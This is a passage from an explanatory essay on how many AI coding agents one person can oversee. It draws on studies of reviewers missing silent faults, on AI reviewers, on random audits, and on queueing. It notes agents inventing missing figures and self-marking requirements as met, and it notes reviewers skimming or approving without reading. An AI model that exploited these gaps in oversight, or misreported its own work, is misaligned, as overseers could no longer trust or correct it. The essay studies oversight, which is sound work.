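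After that surge, the curl project began handling reports of minor vulnerabilities in public. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hopes more people will help assess them, but admits that each report will take as much work as before. Handling reports in public also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw, so the project still keeps serious ones private.

Barriers against careless senders also put off newcomers, who have the least reputation and usually need the most help. In the Copilot study, the least active quarter of contributors increased their output the most. Some of them may become core contributors, so a project that turns them away to save reviewing time may have fewer reviewers later.

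Making senders pay the whole cost would also discourage reports of real flaws, which benefit everyone who uses curl. Stenberg would prefer the companies that build curl into their products to pay for support, so that the project could hire more developers, but he doesn't expect many to do so.

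## How many agents can one person oversee well?

curl's maintainers can't choose how many reports strangers send them, but people who run their own agents can choose how many to start. Simple formulas put an upper limit on that number. They assume that the person checks each piece of work properly, and experiments in which people had to spot an agent's mistakes suggest that this is often untrue.

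### Fan-out

In the early 2000s the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich studied how many robots one person could control, a number they called the fan-out. It depends on how long a robot can work acceptably by itself and how much attention it then needs before it can carry on:

fan-out = unattended time / attention time + 1

Suppose a coding agent works alone for 60 minutes, and a developer then needs 10 minutes to check the result and start the next task. During those 60 minutes the developer can attend to six other agents, so the fan-out is 60 / 10 + 1 = 7. If the agent works alone for 240 minutes and still needs only 10 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 25.

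But an agent that works four times as long will usually produce more to check. If the longer task needs 40 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 240 / 40 + 1 = 7 again. Longer tasks raise the fan-out only if the attention they need grows more slowly than the time the agent works alone.

A higher fan-out doesn't necessarily reduce the time people spend overseeing agents. A developer with a fan-out of 7 gets six hours of agent work for each hour of attention, and one with a fan-out of 25 gets 24 hours. If a team wants 24 hours of agent work a day, raising the fan-out from 7 to 25 cuts the attention it needs from four hours to one. If the team starts as many agents as it can, overseeing them takes the whole day at either fan-out.

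The formula also leaves out the time spent switching between agents. Someone who comes back after an hour has to remember what they asked for and find out what the agent has done. If that takes five minutes, attention time rises from 10 minutes to 15 and the fan-out falls from 7 to 5. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues had 12 employees of a large technology firm run three tasks at once with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Most wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else, but they found its record of its actions long and repetitive. One said it was hard to go back to a task they hadn't checked immediately.

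Switching time also limits the benefit of small tasks. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed split their work into pieces they could test separately, which made each piece easier to check. Suppose a developer divides the 60-minute task into four 15-minute tasks that need two minutes of attention each. The fan-out rises to 8.5 if switching takes no time, but if each switch takes five minutes, it is about 3, compared with 5 for the undivided task.

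### Agents that ask for help

The fan-out formula assumes that a person looks at every task. Managers of people often see only the problems their staff can't solve, which is called management by exception. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) quotes Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who wrote in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

Their paper builds on a model that the economist Luis Garicano introduced in 2000. Workers try each problem first and escalate the ones they can't solve to a more knowledgeable colleague. The number of workers that one such expert can support, called the span, is

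span = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

where z is the share of problems that the workers solve themselves, and h is the time the expert spends on each request, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on a problem. If agents take an hour over each problem and the expert needs 12 minutes per request, h is 0.2. When the agents solve 90% of problems, the expert can support 1 / (0.2 × 0.1) = 50 of them. When they solve 99%, the expert can support 500. In both cases the expert gets five requests an hour, which take up the whole hour.

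This works only if agents can detect their own errors. Suppose they solve 90% of problems but ask for help with just 1%. One expert could still keep up with the requests from 500 agents, and the workload would look the same as with the better agents. But each hour the agents would fail at 50 problems and escalate only five, so 45 wrong answers would go out unflagged. If the expert had to spend three minutes checking every result, and another 12 minutes on each of the 10% that were wrong, the span would fall to 1 / (0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 14 agents.

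Claude Code asks more questions on complex tasks, which is a good sign because it suggests that its requests for help depend partly on difficulty. But an agent has no reason to ask if it has misread the instructions or filled in today's date where the form should have shown an error.

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents to Garicano's model and let people change jobs in response. The result depends on how much the agents know. If they know about as much as the people who used to do the routine work ("basic" agents), the most knowledgeable experts switch to helping agents, and the best of the former workers move up to help the people who still do routine work. More people end up handling exceptions, and human workers get help from less capable experts than before. If the agents know as much as the experts did ("advanced" agents), the least knowledgeable people can take their problems to an agent,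 and the weakest of the former experts go back to routine work.

In this model, as agents improve, people first move into handling exceptions, and later some of them move out. The evidence Ide and Talamàs offer for such reorganisations is anecdotal. One study of investment banks, for instance, found that junior analysts had less contact with senior partners as AI took over tasks that used to involve them. The model also leaves out the most awkward kind of failure, a wrong answer that looks right, because its workers either solve a problem or don't.

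### Why waits grow near full load

Agents don't finish at neat intervals, so several may need the same person at once. Queueing theory gives a simple formula for the average wait:

average wait = checking time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the reviewer's utilisation, the share of working time that checking takes up. With checks that take 10 minutes on average, the waits are as follows:

| Utilisation | Average wait before a check starts |
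|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 3 hours 10 minutes |

When a reviewer goes from being busy 50% of the time to 90%, the wait for a check becomes nine times as long, because the reviewer can clear a backlog only in spare time. Suppose three extra 10-minute checks arrive together. A reviewer who is normally busy half the time has 30 spare minutes an hour and catches up in about an hour. One who is busy 90% of the time has six spare minutes an hour and needs about five hours, during which another group of extra checks may arrive.

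The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that the length of checks varies a lot. If every check took exactly 10 minutes, the waits would be half as long, but they would still rise steeply near full load. When utilisation goes from 80% to 87%, the reviewer does 9% more work but the average wait grows by two-thirds. This may help explain why pull requests at the firms Chen and Stratton studied waited about 60% longer for a reviewer to start.

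A fan-out of 7 therefore works only with a perfect timetable, because the reviewer must be busy every minute. If the seven agents finish at random times, and the length of checks varies as the queue formula assumes, each agent waits about 16 minutes for attention. Together they finish about 4.9 tasks an hour instead of six. Reviewers need some free time to keep waits short, but a manager might mistake it for spare capacity and add more agents.

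Reviewers can also shorten a queue by checking faster. If a reviewer who is busy 90% of the time with 10-minute checks cuts them to five minutes, they will be busy 45% of the time and the average wait will fall from 90 minutes to about four. The faults that a five-minute check misses are much harder to notice than the shorter wait.

### Faults that pass the tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often people catch such faults. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two others it failed the automated tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent fault, meaning that it passed the tests but broke a written requirement. The instructions said that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee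 correct code.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults with a recorded outcome, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. In the easiest task, the agent was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not have exposed the fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have done so at once, because the balance should have been zero.

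Most participants did check. The researchers traced how far each check got:

| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent fault |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that showed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways. The biggest drop is from checking anything to checking something relevant. In 23 tasks, participants only reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for, which an activity log would have recorded as oversight.

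Participants were also confident when they missed the fault, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they gave a rating. After three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done. The share of silent faults that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their confidence hardly changed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Participants were about as likely to check in the second round as in the first, but they chose better what to check and understood the results better.

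Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. If an agent works alone for an hour, those times would give fan-outs of about 6.6 and 11.3. The times overstate how long careful checking takes, because both include instructing the agent and the longer one also includes repairing the fault. Still, a person who misses faults appears able to manage nearly twice as many agents as one who catches them.

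Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did. If that holds more widely, experience with agents won't replace knowledge of the work. Bainbridge expected operators to lose that knowledge.

It's hard to say whether professionals would do better at work. They know their own code and have more to lose, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. But two-thirds of the tasks in the experiment contained a fault, so participants had more reason than usual to be suspicious. They fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak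 evidence, but if the pattern holds, people may miss most of the silent faults made by agents that are nearly always right.

### Better displays and unchanged catch rates

Perhaps people would catch more errors if agents explained their work better. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three small studies. In the first, participants oversaw three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online basket, listing a website's tuna appetiser recipes, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. One of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe lists and ten of 12 aquarium calculations. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made up an estimate. Three people noticed, but none reached the correct answer.

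Some errors were a matter of opinion. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted the average price, one the highest and one the weekend price. Another participant knew that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five were enough, though a different reviewer might have sent the list back.

In the second study, 12 people judged answers that the agent had already produced, using three kinds of summary:

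| Summary of the agent's work | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of its steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Participants did best with the list of requirements, but they took about a third longer with it. Each summary came with different tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. Participants' comments offer a plausible explanation for the flowchart's poor result. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still copy the wrong price.

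The researchers then built the list of requirements into a full display, with links to the relevant screenshots and web pages, and compared it with the original display. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 73% with the original display to 77% with the new one. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small improvement came entirely from right answers, since participants wrongly rejected two of these with the original display and none with the new one.

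With the new display, participants took 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer, down from 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. Green check marks may have reassured them, since the display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met. A company that used this display could have each person oversee more agents, and its staff would raise fewer doubts while letting through the same share of wrong answers.

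The sample is tiny, and participants could do the tasks themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life, so their normal catch rate could be lower than 13 in 24.

### What developers check instead

The experienced developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study used shortcuts that would miss many of the faults in these experiments. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Many relied on the code passing tests, as the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* did. Others skimmed the names of new functions or the agent's summary of its changes. When the work involved a language or code library they didn't know, some simply trusted the agent. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, had released a feature written in it after reading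 every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

These were interviews, so they don't show how many faults the shortcuts let through. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. Some shortcuts may work well. Passing tests, for example, are good evidence if a person has made sure that the tests cover what the customer wants. One developer thought that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code. That developer would still have to check the tests, though they would be shorter than the code.

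How closely developers checked also depended on how much harm a mistake could do. One developer approved every line of code that other systems relied on. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration. Checking less saved the second developer work and probably did no harm.

### Fifty prompts later

Repeated approvals are even less reliable than code checks, judging by an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. During each session, it replaced one of Claude Code's permission requests with an obviously dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

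Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most of these requests with its own automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where deleting a file would have had no consequences for them. Even so, the decline within a session fits the old finding that people can watch for rare events for only about half an hour. A fan-out formula leaves out this decline because it counts every minute of attention equally.

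A survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, suggests that close oversight is also tiring (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). People who used several AI tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk of "brain fry", the researchers' term for mental fatigue from using or overseeing more AI than a person can cope with. Workers whose jobs required a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose jobs required little (Rogelberg, *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, 2026).

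The survey can't show that oversight caused the strain, because jobs with a lot of AI oversight may be more demanding in other ways. The percentages also compare people's ratings of how they felt, so 14% more effort doesn't mean 14% more time. In ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*, some 26% of marketing staff reported brain fry, compared with 18% of software developers and about 9% of managers and leaders. Managers supervise for a living, so their low rate suggests that supervision in general isn't the problem, unless they use less AI.

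If tired people also check less carefully, adding agents could make a person catch a smaller share of faults across all their agents, including those they used to oversee well. The most direct test would be to give the same people different numbers of agents and measure how many faults they caught, but none of these studies did that.

### Freed capacity or oversight in name only

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy offers the most encouraging evidence that people can do less oversight without getting worse results. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate doubled on the hardest tasks Anthropic's staff gave it, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, as one would expect if the agent needed less help. The study counted interventions rather than minutes, and it comes from the company that makes the tool, whose staff know it unusually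 well.

It is harder to interpret the study's finding that experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often. The Decoder, a technology news site, stresses that interruptions rose only a little compared with the extra freedom users gave their agents. Users who interrupted only when something was obviously wrong would have missed the silent faults.

Settings files show that by June 2026, 48% of the people who used Claude Code from a command line had created standing rules that in practice allowed it to run almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. These users have less to approve, but nothing in the figures suggests that they first found out how often the agent did damage.

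Spending less time on review is a real saving only if no more faults get through. Suppose agents complete 100 tasks, ten of which contain a fault, and a reviewer's 10-minute checks catch six. The reviewer spends 1,000 minutes and lets four faults through. Five-minute checks that catch only three faults would halve the time but let seven through. If the agents improve so that only four tasks in 100 contain a fault, the same five-minute checks let through about three. The reviewer then saves 500 minutes and lets through fewer faults than the original four.

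The reviewer's recorded hours are the same in both cases. The saving can also disappear if the team uses the free time to take on more work. If the improved agents do 200 tasks and each check takes five minutes, the reviewer again spends 1,000 minutes and misses between five and six faults. Whether that is worse depends on what the extra 100 tasks are worth and how much harm each fault does.

A company can estimate its catch rate by planting faults in work that is waiting for review, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands, and removing any that a reviewer misses. With fifty planted faults, it could measure a catch rate of 40% to within about 14 percentage points. It could estimate how many real faults the agents produce by having someone recheck a random sample of accepted work much more slowly. At the company that doubled its output, both checks would show whether the reviewers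 behind the growing number of silent approvals had read the code and found nothing wrong.

The improvement after feedback in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment suggests that planted faults may also keep reviewers alert. The company would have to choose faults that resemble the agents' real ones, because a reviewer who learns to spot crude fakes could still miss a wrong refund.

Approvals given without reading the work may do further damage if AI companies train on them. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which careless oversight teaches later models that faulty work is acceptable. They recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and deliberately slowing down some decisions. All three measures reduce the number of agents one person can oversee. A company that measured the share of errors its overseers catch could find out whether the measures justify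 that reduction, and could add agents until the share began to fall.

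## Can AI reviewers and more reliable agents bring the load down?

A company that wants each person to oversee more agents can have AI systems do some of the checking, or wait for agents that make fewer mistakes. In the equation W = N × f × t + C, an AI reviewer would reduce the share of tasks that people check (f) or the time each check takes (t). More reliable agents would reduce the time people spend on corrections (C) and might make it safe to check fewer tasks. Both changes are under way, but the number of tasks (N) is also growing.

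### GitHub's AI reviewer

In February 2025 GitHub released a preview of Copilot Reviewer, which reads a pull request, points out possible bugs and suggests improvements. A human maintainer still decides whether to merge. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied how the tool affected maintainers' work. All three also worked on the earlier study of how Copilot changed what occasional and core contributors do. Their new data covered 3,937 open-source projects, written mainly in Python, from March 2024 to February 2026. They used a staggered difference-in-differences design to compare 689 maintainers who began to get reviews from the tool with 1,902 who never did.

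After the tool arrived, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and each request had about 14% more review comments, which implies roughly 25% more comments in total (1.10 × 1.14 ≈ 1.25). Copilot may have written some of them, but maintainers still had to read them.

People submitted about 8% more pull requests and bots about 5% more. People's submissions jumped in the first month, then fell back and eventually dropped below the comparison group's, while bots' submissions kept growing. Most of these bots were simple programs that follow fixed rules. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts belonged to AI agents, and they submitted 1.7% of all pull requests, so the study is weak evidence of how AI reviewers handle a large volume of agents' work.

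The tool's effect on speed also depended on who had submitted the code. If Copilot had reviewed an open pull request, maintainers were 4.2% more likely to merge it at any given moment when it came from a person, and 21.5% less likely when it came from a bot. If the chance of a merge stays constant over time, an average wait of 24 hours would fall to about 23 for a person's pull request and rise to about 31 for a bot's. The advantage shrank as pull requests got longer.

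The increase in workload may be partly an illusion. Xu and colleagues date adoption from the first time Copilot appears in a maintainer's reviews, and it is more likely to appear in a busy month because there are more pull requests for it to review. This could partly explain the jump in the first month and the later decline. They excluded each maintainer's first Copilot-reviewed pull request, which reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it. They also had no record of how long anyone spent reviewing. Still, if the tool had greatly reduced maintainers' work, these figures would probably show some sign of it.

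### Faster reviews, but no easier to keep up

Developers who review with AI tend to like it. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 68% said AI had made their reviewing faster and 11% said slower. On quality, 78% thought AI had made their reviews better and 4% thought worse.

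Yet 56% said keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews had become harder since their colleagues began writing code with AI, while 22% said it had become easier. Both answers make sense if each review takes less time but there are many more reviews.

Newman and colleagues also checked whether people who used AI for reviewing had less trouble keeping up. None of their four measures of use and exposure was associated with less difficulty, and people who had used AI for reviewing reported slightly more. The tools probably didn't cause this, since people may turn to them because they are already overloaded. One developer, for example, built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill eight hours a day.

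This is weak evidence that AI reviewers don't help. About 82% of respondents had used AI for reviewing, which left few non-users for comparison, and the users who were struggling might have struggled more without it. The survey also measured how people felt about their workload, not how many hours they spent on it.

The AI comments take time to check and, like drafted replies to patients, give people more to read. Among developers who had encountered them, 89% checked whether they were valid or relevant, and 28% said the comments were difficult or slow to verify at least half the time. More than half said the comments were too long or complicated at least half the time, and a similar share said the comments missed important problems that often.

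About 71% of reviewers also said they now concentrated more on higher-level questions, such as a change's purpose and design. AI tools can free people for this by catching small errors, but the questions that remain may take longer to answer. One interviewee described an AI-written fix for an email program that solved the reported problem but would have disrupted the way people normally view their mail. The team noticed this only after accepting the fix.

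When developers chose the two most helpful remedies they had used or seen, apart from AI review itself, the most popular was for authors to review their own code before submitting it, by hand or with AI. The most common choices were as follows:

| Remedy | Share who put it in their top two |
|---|---|
| Authors review their own code first | 27% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 26% |
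| Better documentation of unwritten knowledge about the code | 19% |
| Managers encourage code review | 16% |
| Authors submit only when the change is ready | 15% |

Only 11% chose more people or hours for reviewing. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors complete rounds of AI review before asking a colleague to review their code. The author knows what the change was for and may resolve an AI comment faster than a reviewer could. But the rankings measure developers' preferences, not time saved, and an early check can lead to a second one. One engineering manager asked a team to run a review agent before submitting code, then ran the same check again to see whether they had done it.

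### When an agent does the inspecting

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. It divided each project's history into three periods: before it had AI reviewers, after a language model began to comment on pull requests, and after the first AI agent joined. An agent can look up other parts of the program and run tools before it comments.

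They measured speed as days from submission to decision per thousand changed lines. In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, the figure fell from 8.5 before AI to 6.0 with agents. In projects that used few AI reviewers until agents arrived and then adopted them quickly, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9. It hardly changed in the remaining 22% of projects, which had relied heavily on the earlier AI reviewers.

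Dividing by length can make reviews look faster when only the changes have grown. A 250-line pull request open for two days scores eight days per thousand lines, while a 500-line one open just as long scores four. In the two groups that sped up, projects tended to use agent reviewers on larger changes, which could explain part of the improvement. The researchers also compared each project with its own past. Awan found that reviews got faster even in projects without active agents, so some of the change might have happened anyway.

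In the study's reviews that agents started or that involved several agents, agents did the inspection 75% to 95% of the time. They posted a summary, and a person then wrote one short comment. In one case the person replied, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change.

But when a person commented first and one of the earlier AI reviewers joined in, people typically wrote four comments instead of the two they wrote without AI, and the reviews were slower. As in breast screening, the saving seems to come from people no longer doing part of the job. Whether it is a real saving depends on how well the agent inspects the code, which the review records don't show.

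Zhong and colleagues looked for warning signs in the review process, such as a wait of more than two days, a change of more than 500 lines, or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. Between 69% and 76% of reviews by people alone had at least one of these signs, compared with 78% to 94% of those that involved AI reviewers. Most of the difference came from reliance on a single reviewer, which was found in 16% of reviews by people alone and an average of 53% of those with agents. A project that sends every change to the same AI reviewer meets that definition automatically, so the higher rate isn't evidence of more bugs. But if the AI reviewer tends to overlook a certain kind of fault, it will do so throughout the project.

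### Work that has no test

Reviewers can test code by running it, but they have no equivalent test for choosing between two research plans. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models make such choices. They asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a model, discuss disagreements with a partner and then revise their scores. *TASTE* kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers felt strongly confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five.

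The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would have agreed with them in 77%. Random guessing would match the researchers' choice half the time, and with only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Nearly all the models' scores were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing.

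People found the task hard too. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The 77% applies after discussion, and only to pairs with a clear favourite. The labels also record the researchers' opinions, not which project would have produced better results, so a model could disagree with a label and be right.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers and Fable both had too little time. The reader estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable used little computing power and apparently couldn't search the web. More effort might improve both scores. Fable also reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, so the gap may close soon.

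Another test, *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), measures how well models judge choices that come up during long research and engineering tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%. This is similar to Fable's result but on stricter scoring, because a model has to pick the right option whichever of the two is shown first. Random guessing would score 25%. Models therefore have some judgement about such choices, but too little to make them without supervision. If the same is true of design decisions in software, AI is least ready to take over the part of reviewing that Newman and colleagues' respondents say they now concentrate on.

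### When similar models write and review

An AI reviewer may also be prone to the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the code. A model that misreads a requirement when writing a program may well misread it again when reviewing the program. For example, if an agent fills an empty date field with today's date, a reviewer with the same training may not flag this as an error.

AI products often review code they wrote themselves. According to *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), Copilot reviewed 166,442 pull requests written by Copilot and 21,022 written by other products, so 89% were its own. For OpenAI's Codex, the share was 87%. Even within one product, though, the company may use one model to write code and another to review it.

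These reviewers did not seem to go easy on their own product's work. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on each of its own pull requests and 1.49 on each of the others, while Codex left about 0.9 on both. But comment counts cannot reveal a shared blind spot, because a reviewer could leave ten correct remarks about style and still miss the date.

Suppose agents submit 100 faulty changes and an AI reviewer catches 60. A second reviewer who also catches 60% of faults, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, would catch 24 of the remaining 40, leaving 16. A near-copy of the first reviewer might catch only four, leaving 36. In both cases, the project would record two reviews for every change.

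A company could measure this with random human audits, the same slow rechecks that show how many faults agents produce. Experts would check the work without seeing the AI reviewers' comments, then compare the faults they found with those the AI reviewers found. If the second AI reviewer catches 60% of all faults but only 10% of those the first one missed, the two share blind spots, and the company would do better to replace one of them with a different model, a test or a person.

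Audits can also stop oversight from growing with the volume of work, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its own size. Bell's inspectors saved work for much the same reason. If 4% of accepted changes are faulty, a sample of 500 will measure that rate to within about 1.7 percentage points, whether the agents made 5,000 changes or 50,000. Auditing the sample at 30 minutes per change takes 250 hours in either case, while reading all 50,000 changes for ten minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours.

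Sampling is a poor way to catch rare but serious faults. If one change in 1,000 contains such a fault, a sample of 500 changes has about a 61% chance of containing none, while the full set of 50,000 would contain about 50. The auditors will also miss some faults, as most participants did in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, so the measured fault rate would be too low. A company would still need to check every change to its most sensitive systems.

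People currently seem to review a smaller share of the work where agents do more of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covers the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, and for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, it was below 30%. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap between AI and other pull requests, which suggests that a small number of very prolific people account for it. A random audit would often pick these people's changes, because they submit so many.

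### Agents that fail less often

If agents made no mistakes, nobody would need to check them, but available success rates are far from perfect. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, of the research tasks given to its agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the results depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model. They failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. Agents are already taking over some of the monitoring of training runs, which is itself oversight of a machine, much like the monitoring that Bainbridge's plant operators did.

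Although the success rate doubled, failures fell by only 30%, from 77 to 54 out of every 100 tasks. If researchers gave their agents 43% more tasks in October than in March, they had as many failures to deal with as before. If they gave them twice as many, they had about 40% more failures. The comparison may understate the agents' progress, because people tend to hand over harder tasks as agents improve.

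Researchers also have to check the successes, because they don't know in advance which 46 tasks out of 100 the agent will complete successfully. In Huang and colleagues' model, skipping a check made sense when the AI was right 95% of the time but not when it was right 65% of the time. By that example, researchers should still check most of this work, so a rise in the success rate from 23% to 46% means fewer corrections but almost as many checks. Further progress could reduce the workload more once agents are reliable enough for people to leave whole types of task unchecked.

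Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If the other 12% would have needed as much attention as the rest, leaving them to agents saves 12% of people's time, but a 14% rise in the number of changes would cancel that saving. The 88% figure only approximates the share of changes that people check, because steering can include writing the instructions and people may also have read some of the other 12%.

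The following month, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term means AI systems helping people design, train and debug the next generation of AI. This is consistent with the 88%, because agents can speed up a lab's research while people still take part in nearly every change.

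### How far the time per task would have to fall

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. If the number of tasks grew as fast, the human time spent overseeing each task would have to fall to about 22% of its earlier level to keep the total constant. A team that spends an average of ten minutes overseeing each task would have to cut that to about two minutes and ten seconds after one year, and to about 28 seconds after two years of growth at the same rate.

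The team could also check fewer tasks and still spend ten minutes on each. At DeepMind, if the time per change stayed the same, the share of changes that need a person would have to drop from 88% to 19% in a year.

Computing capacity is only a rough guide to the number of tasks, because agents use more of it on harder problems or when several of them try the same one. If the typical task needed twice as much computing power, a 4.6-fold increase in capacity would support only 2.3 times as many tasks, and the human time per task would have to fall by 57% to keep the total workload constant. Some of the new capacity will also run AI reviewers, which add no work for people unless someone reads their comments. Companies may not find enough useful work for all the new capacity, and Epoch expects its growth to slow.

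OpenAI's research organisation already used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If an agent-workday is eight hours and each hour of agent work takes ten minutes of a person's attention, each researcher would spend about four hours a day on agents. With 4.6 times as much agent work, that would rise to 19 hours. To keep it at four, researchers could spend little more than two minutes on each hour of agent work.

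A person can save that much work by checking one final report instead of ten intermediate steps, provided the report reveals the mistakes. But an improvement on this scale would have to happen every year for as long as the volume kept growing at the same rate.

### More control or the end of review

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. They compare this with industrialisation, when machines took over much physical labour and many people's work shifted to operating and monitoring them. Their idea of control is broader than oversight, because it can include specifying what an AI system should do.

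Others expect AI to do most of the checking as well. Newman and colleagues cite researchers who declare "the end of code review" on the grounds that agents have overtaken human inspection. They also describe StrongDM, a software company that tells its agents that humans must not review the code.

People who want to automate the checking can point out that an AI reviewer only has to be better than the person it replaces. Anthropic's testers let most dangerous commands through, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* failed to fix most silent faults. A company that pays people to skim thousands of changes might prevent more harm by spending the same money on better tests and random audits. Human reviewers also get tired as the volume grows, whereas a company can run more copies of an AI reviewer.

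Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably reply that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using, so companies have a commercial reason to keep people in charge. Someone still has to decide what the tests should cover, how much risk is acceptable and whether the AI reviewer works properly. When AI takes over one kind of check, people may move on to the next, as the developers who now concentrate on design have done. The weak results on research proposals suggest that people will keep doing some of this work for a while.

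The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because oversight can become a larger share of human work even as total working hours fall. Suppose someone used to spend 38 hours a week writing code and two hours checking a colleague's. If agents now write the code and the same person oversees them for 20 hours, the working week has halved, but oversight has grown from two hours to 20 and is now the whole job. Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about oversight's share of the work, and people who expect AI to save labour would be right about the total hours.

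### Where rules require a person

Some checks will remain human however good AI becomes, because rules require a person to do them. Newman and colleagues mention two private examples: OWASP, which publishes security guidance, and Debian, which makes a free operating system. Both call for human review of every pull request, citing security and the need for someone to take responsibility.

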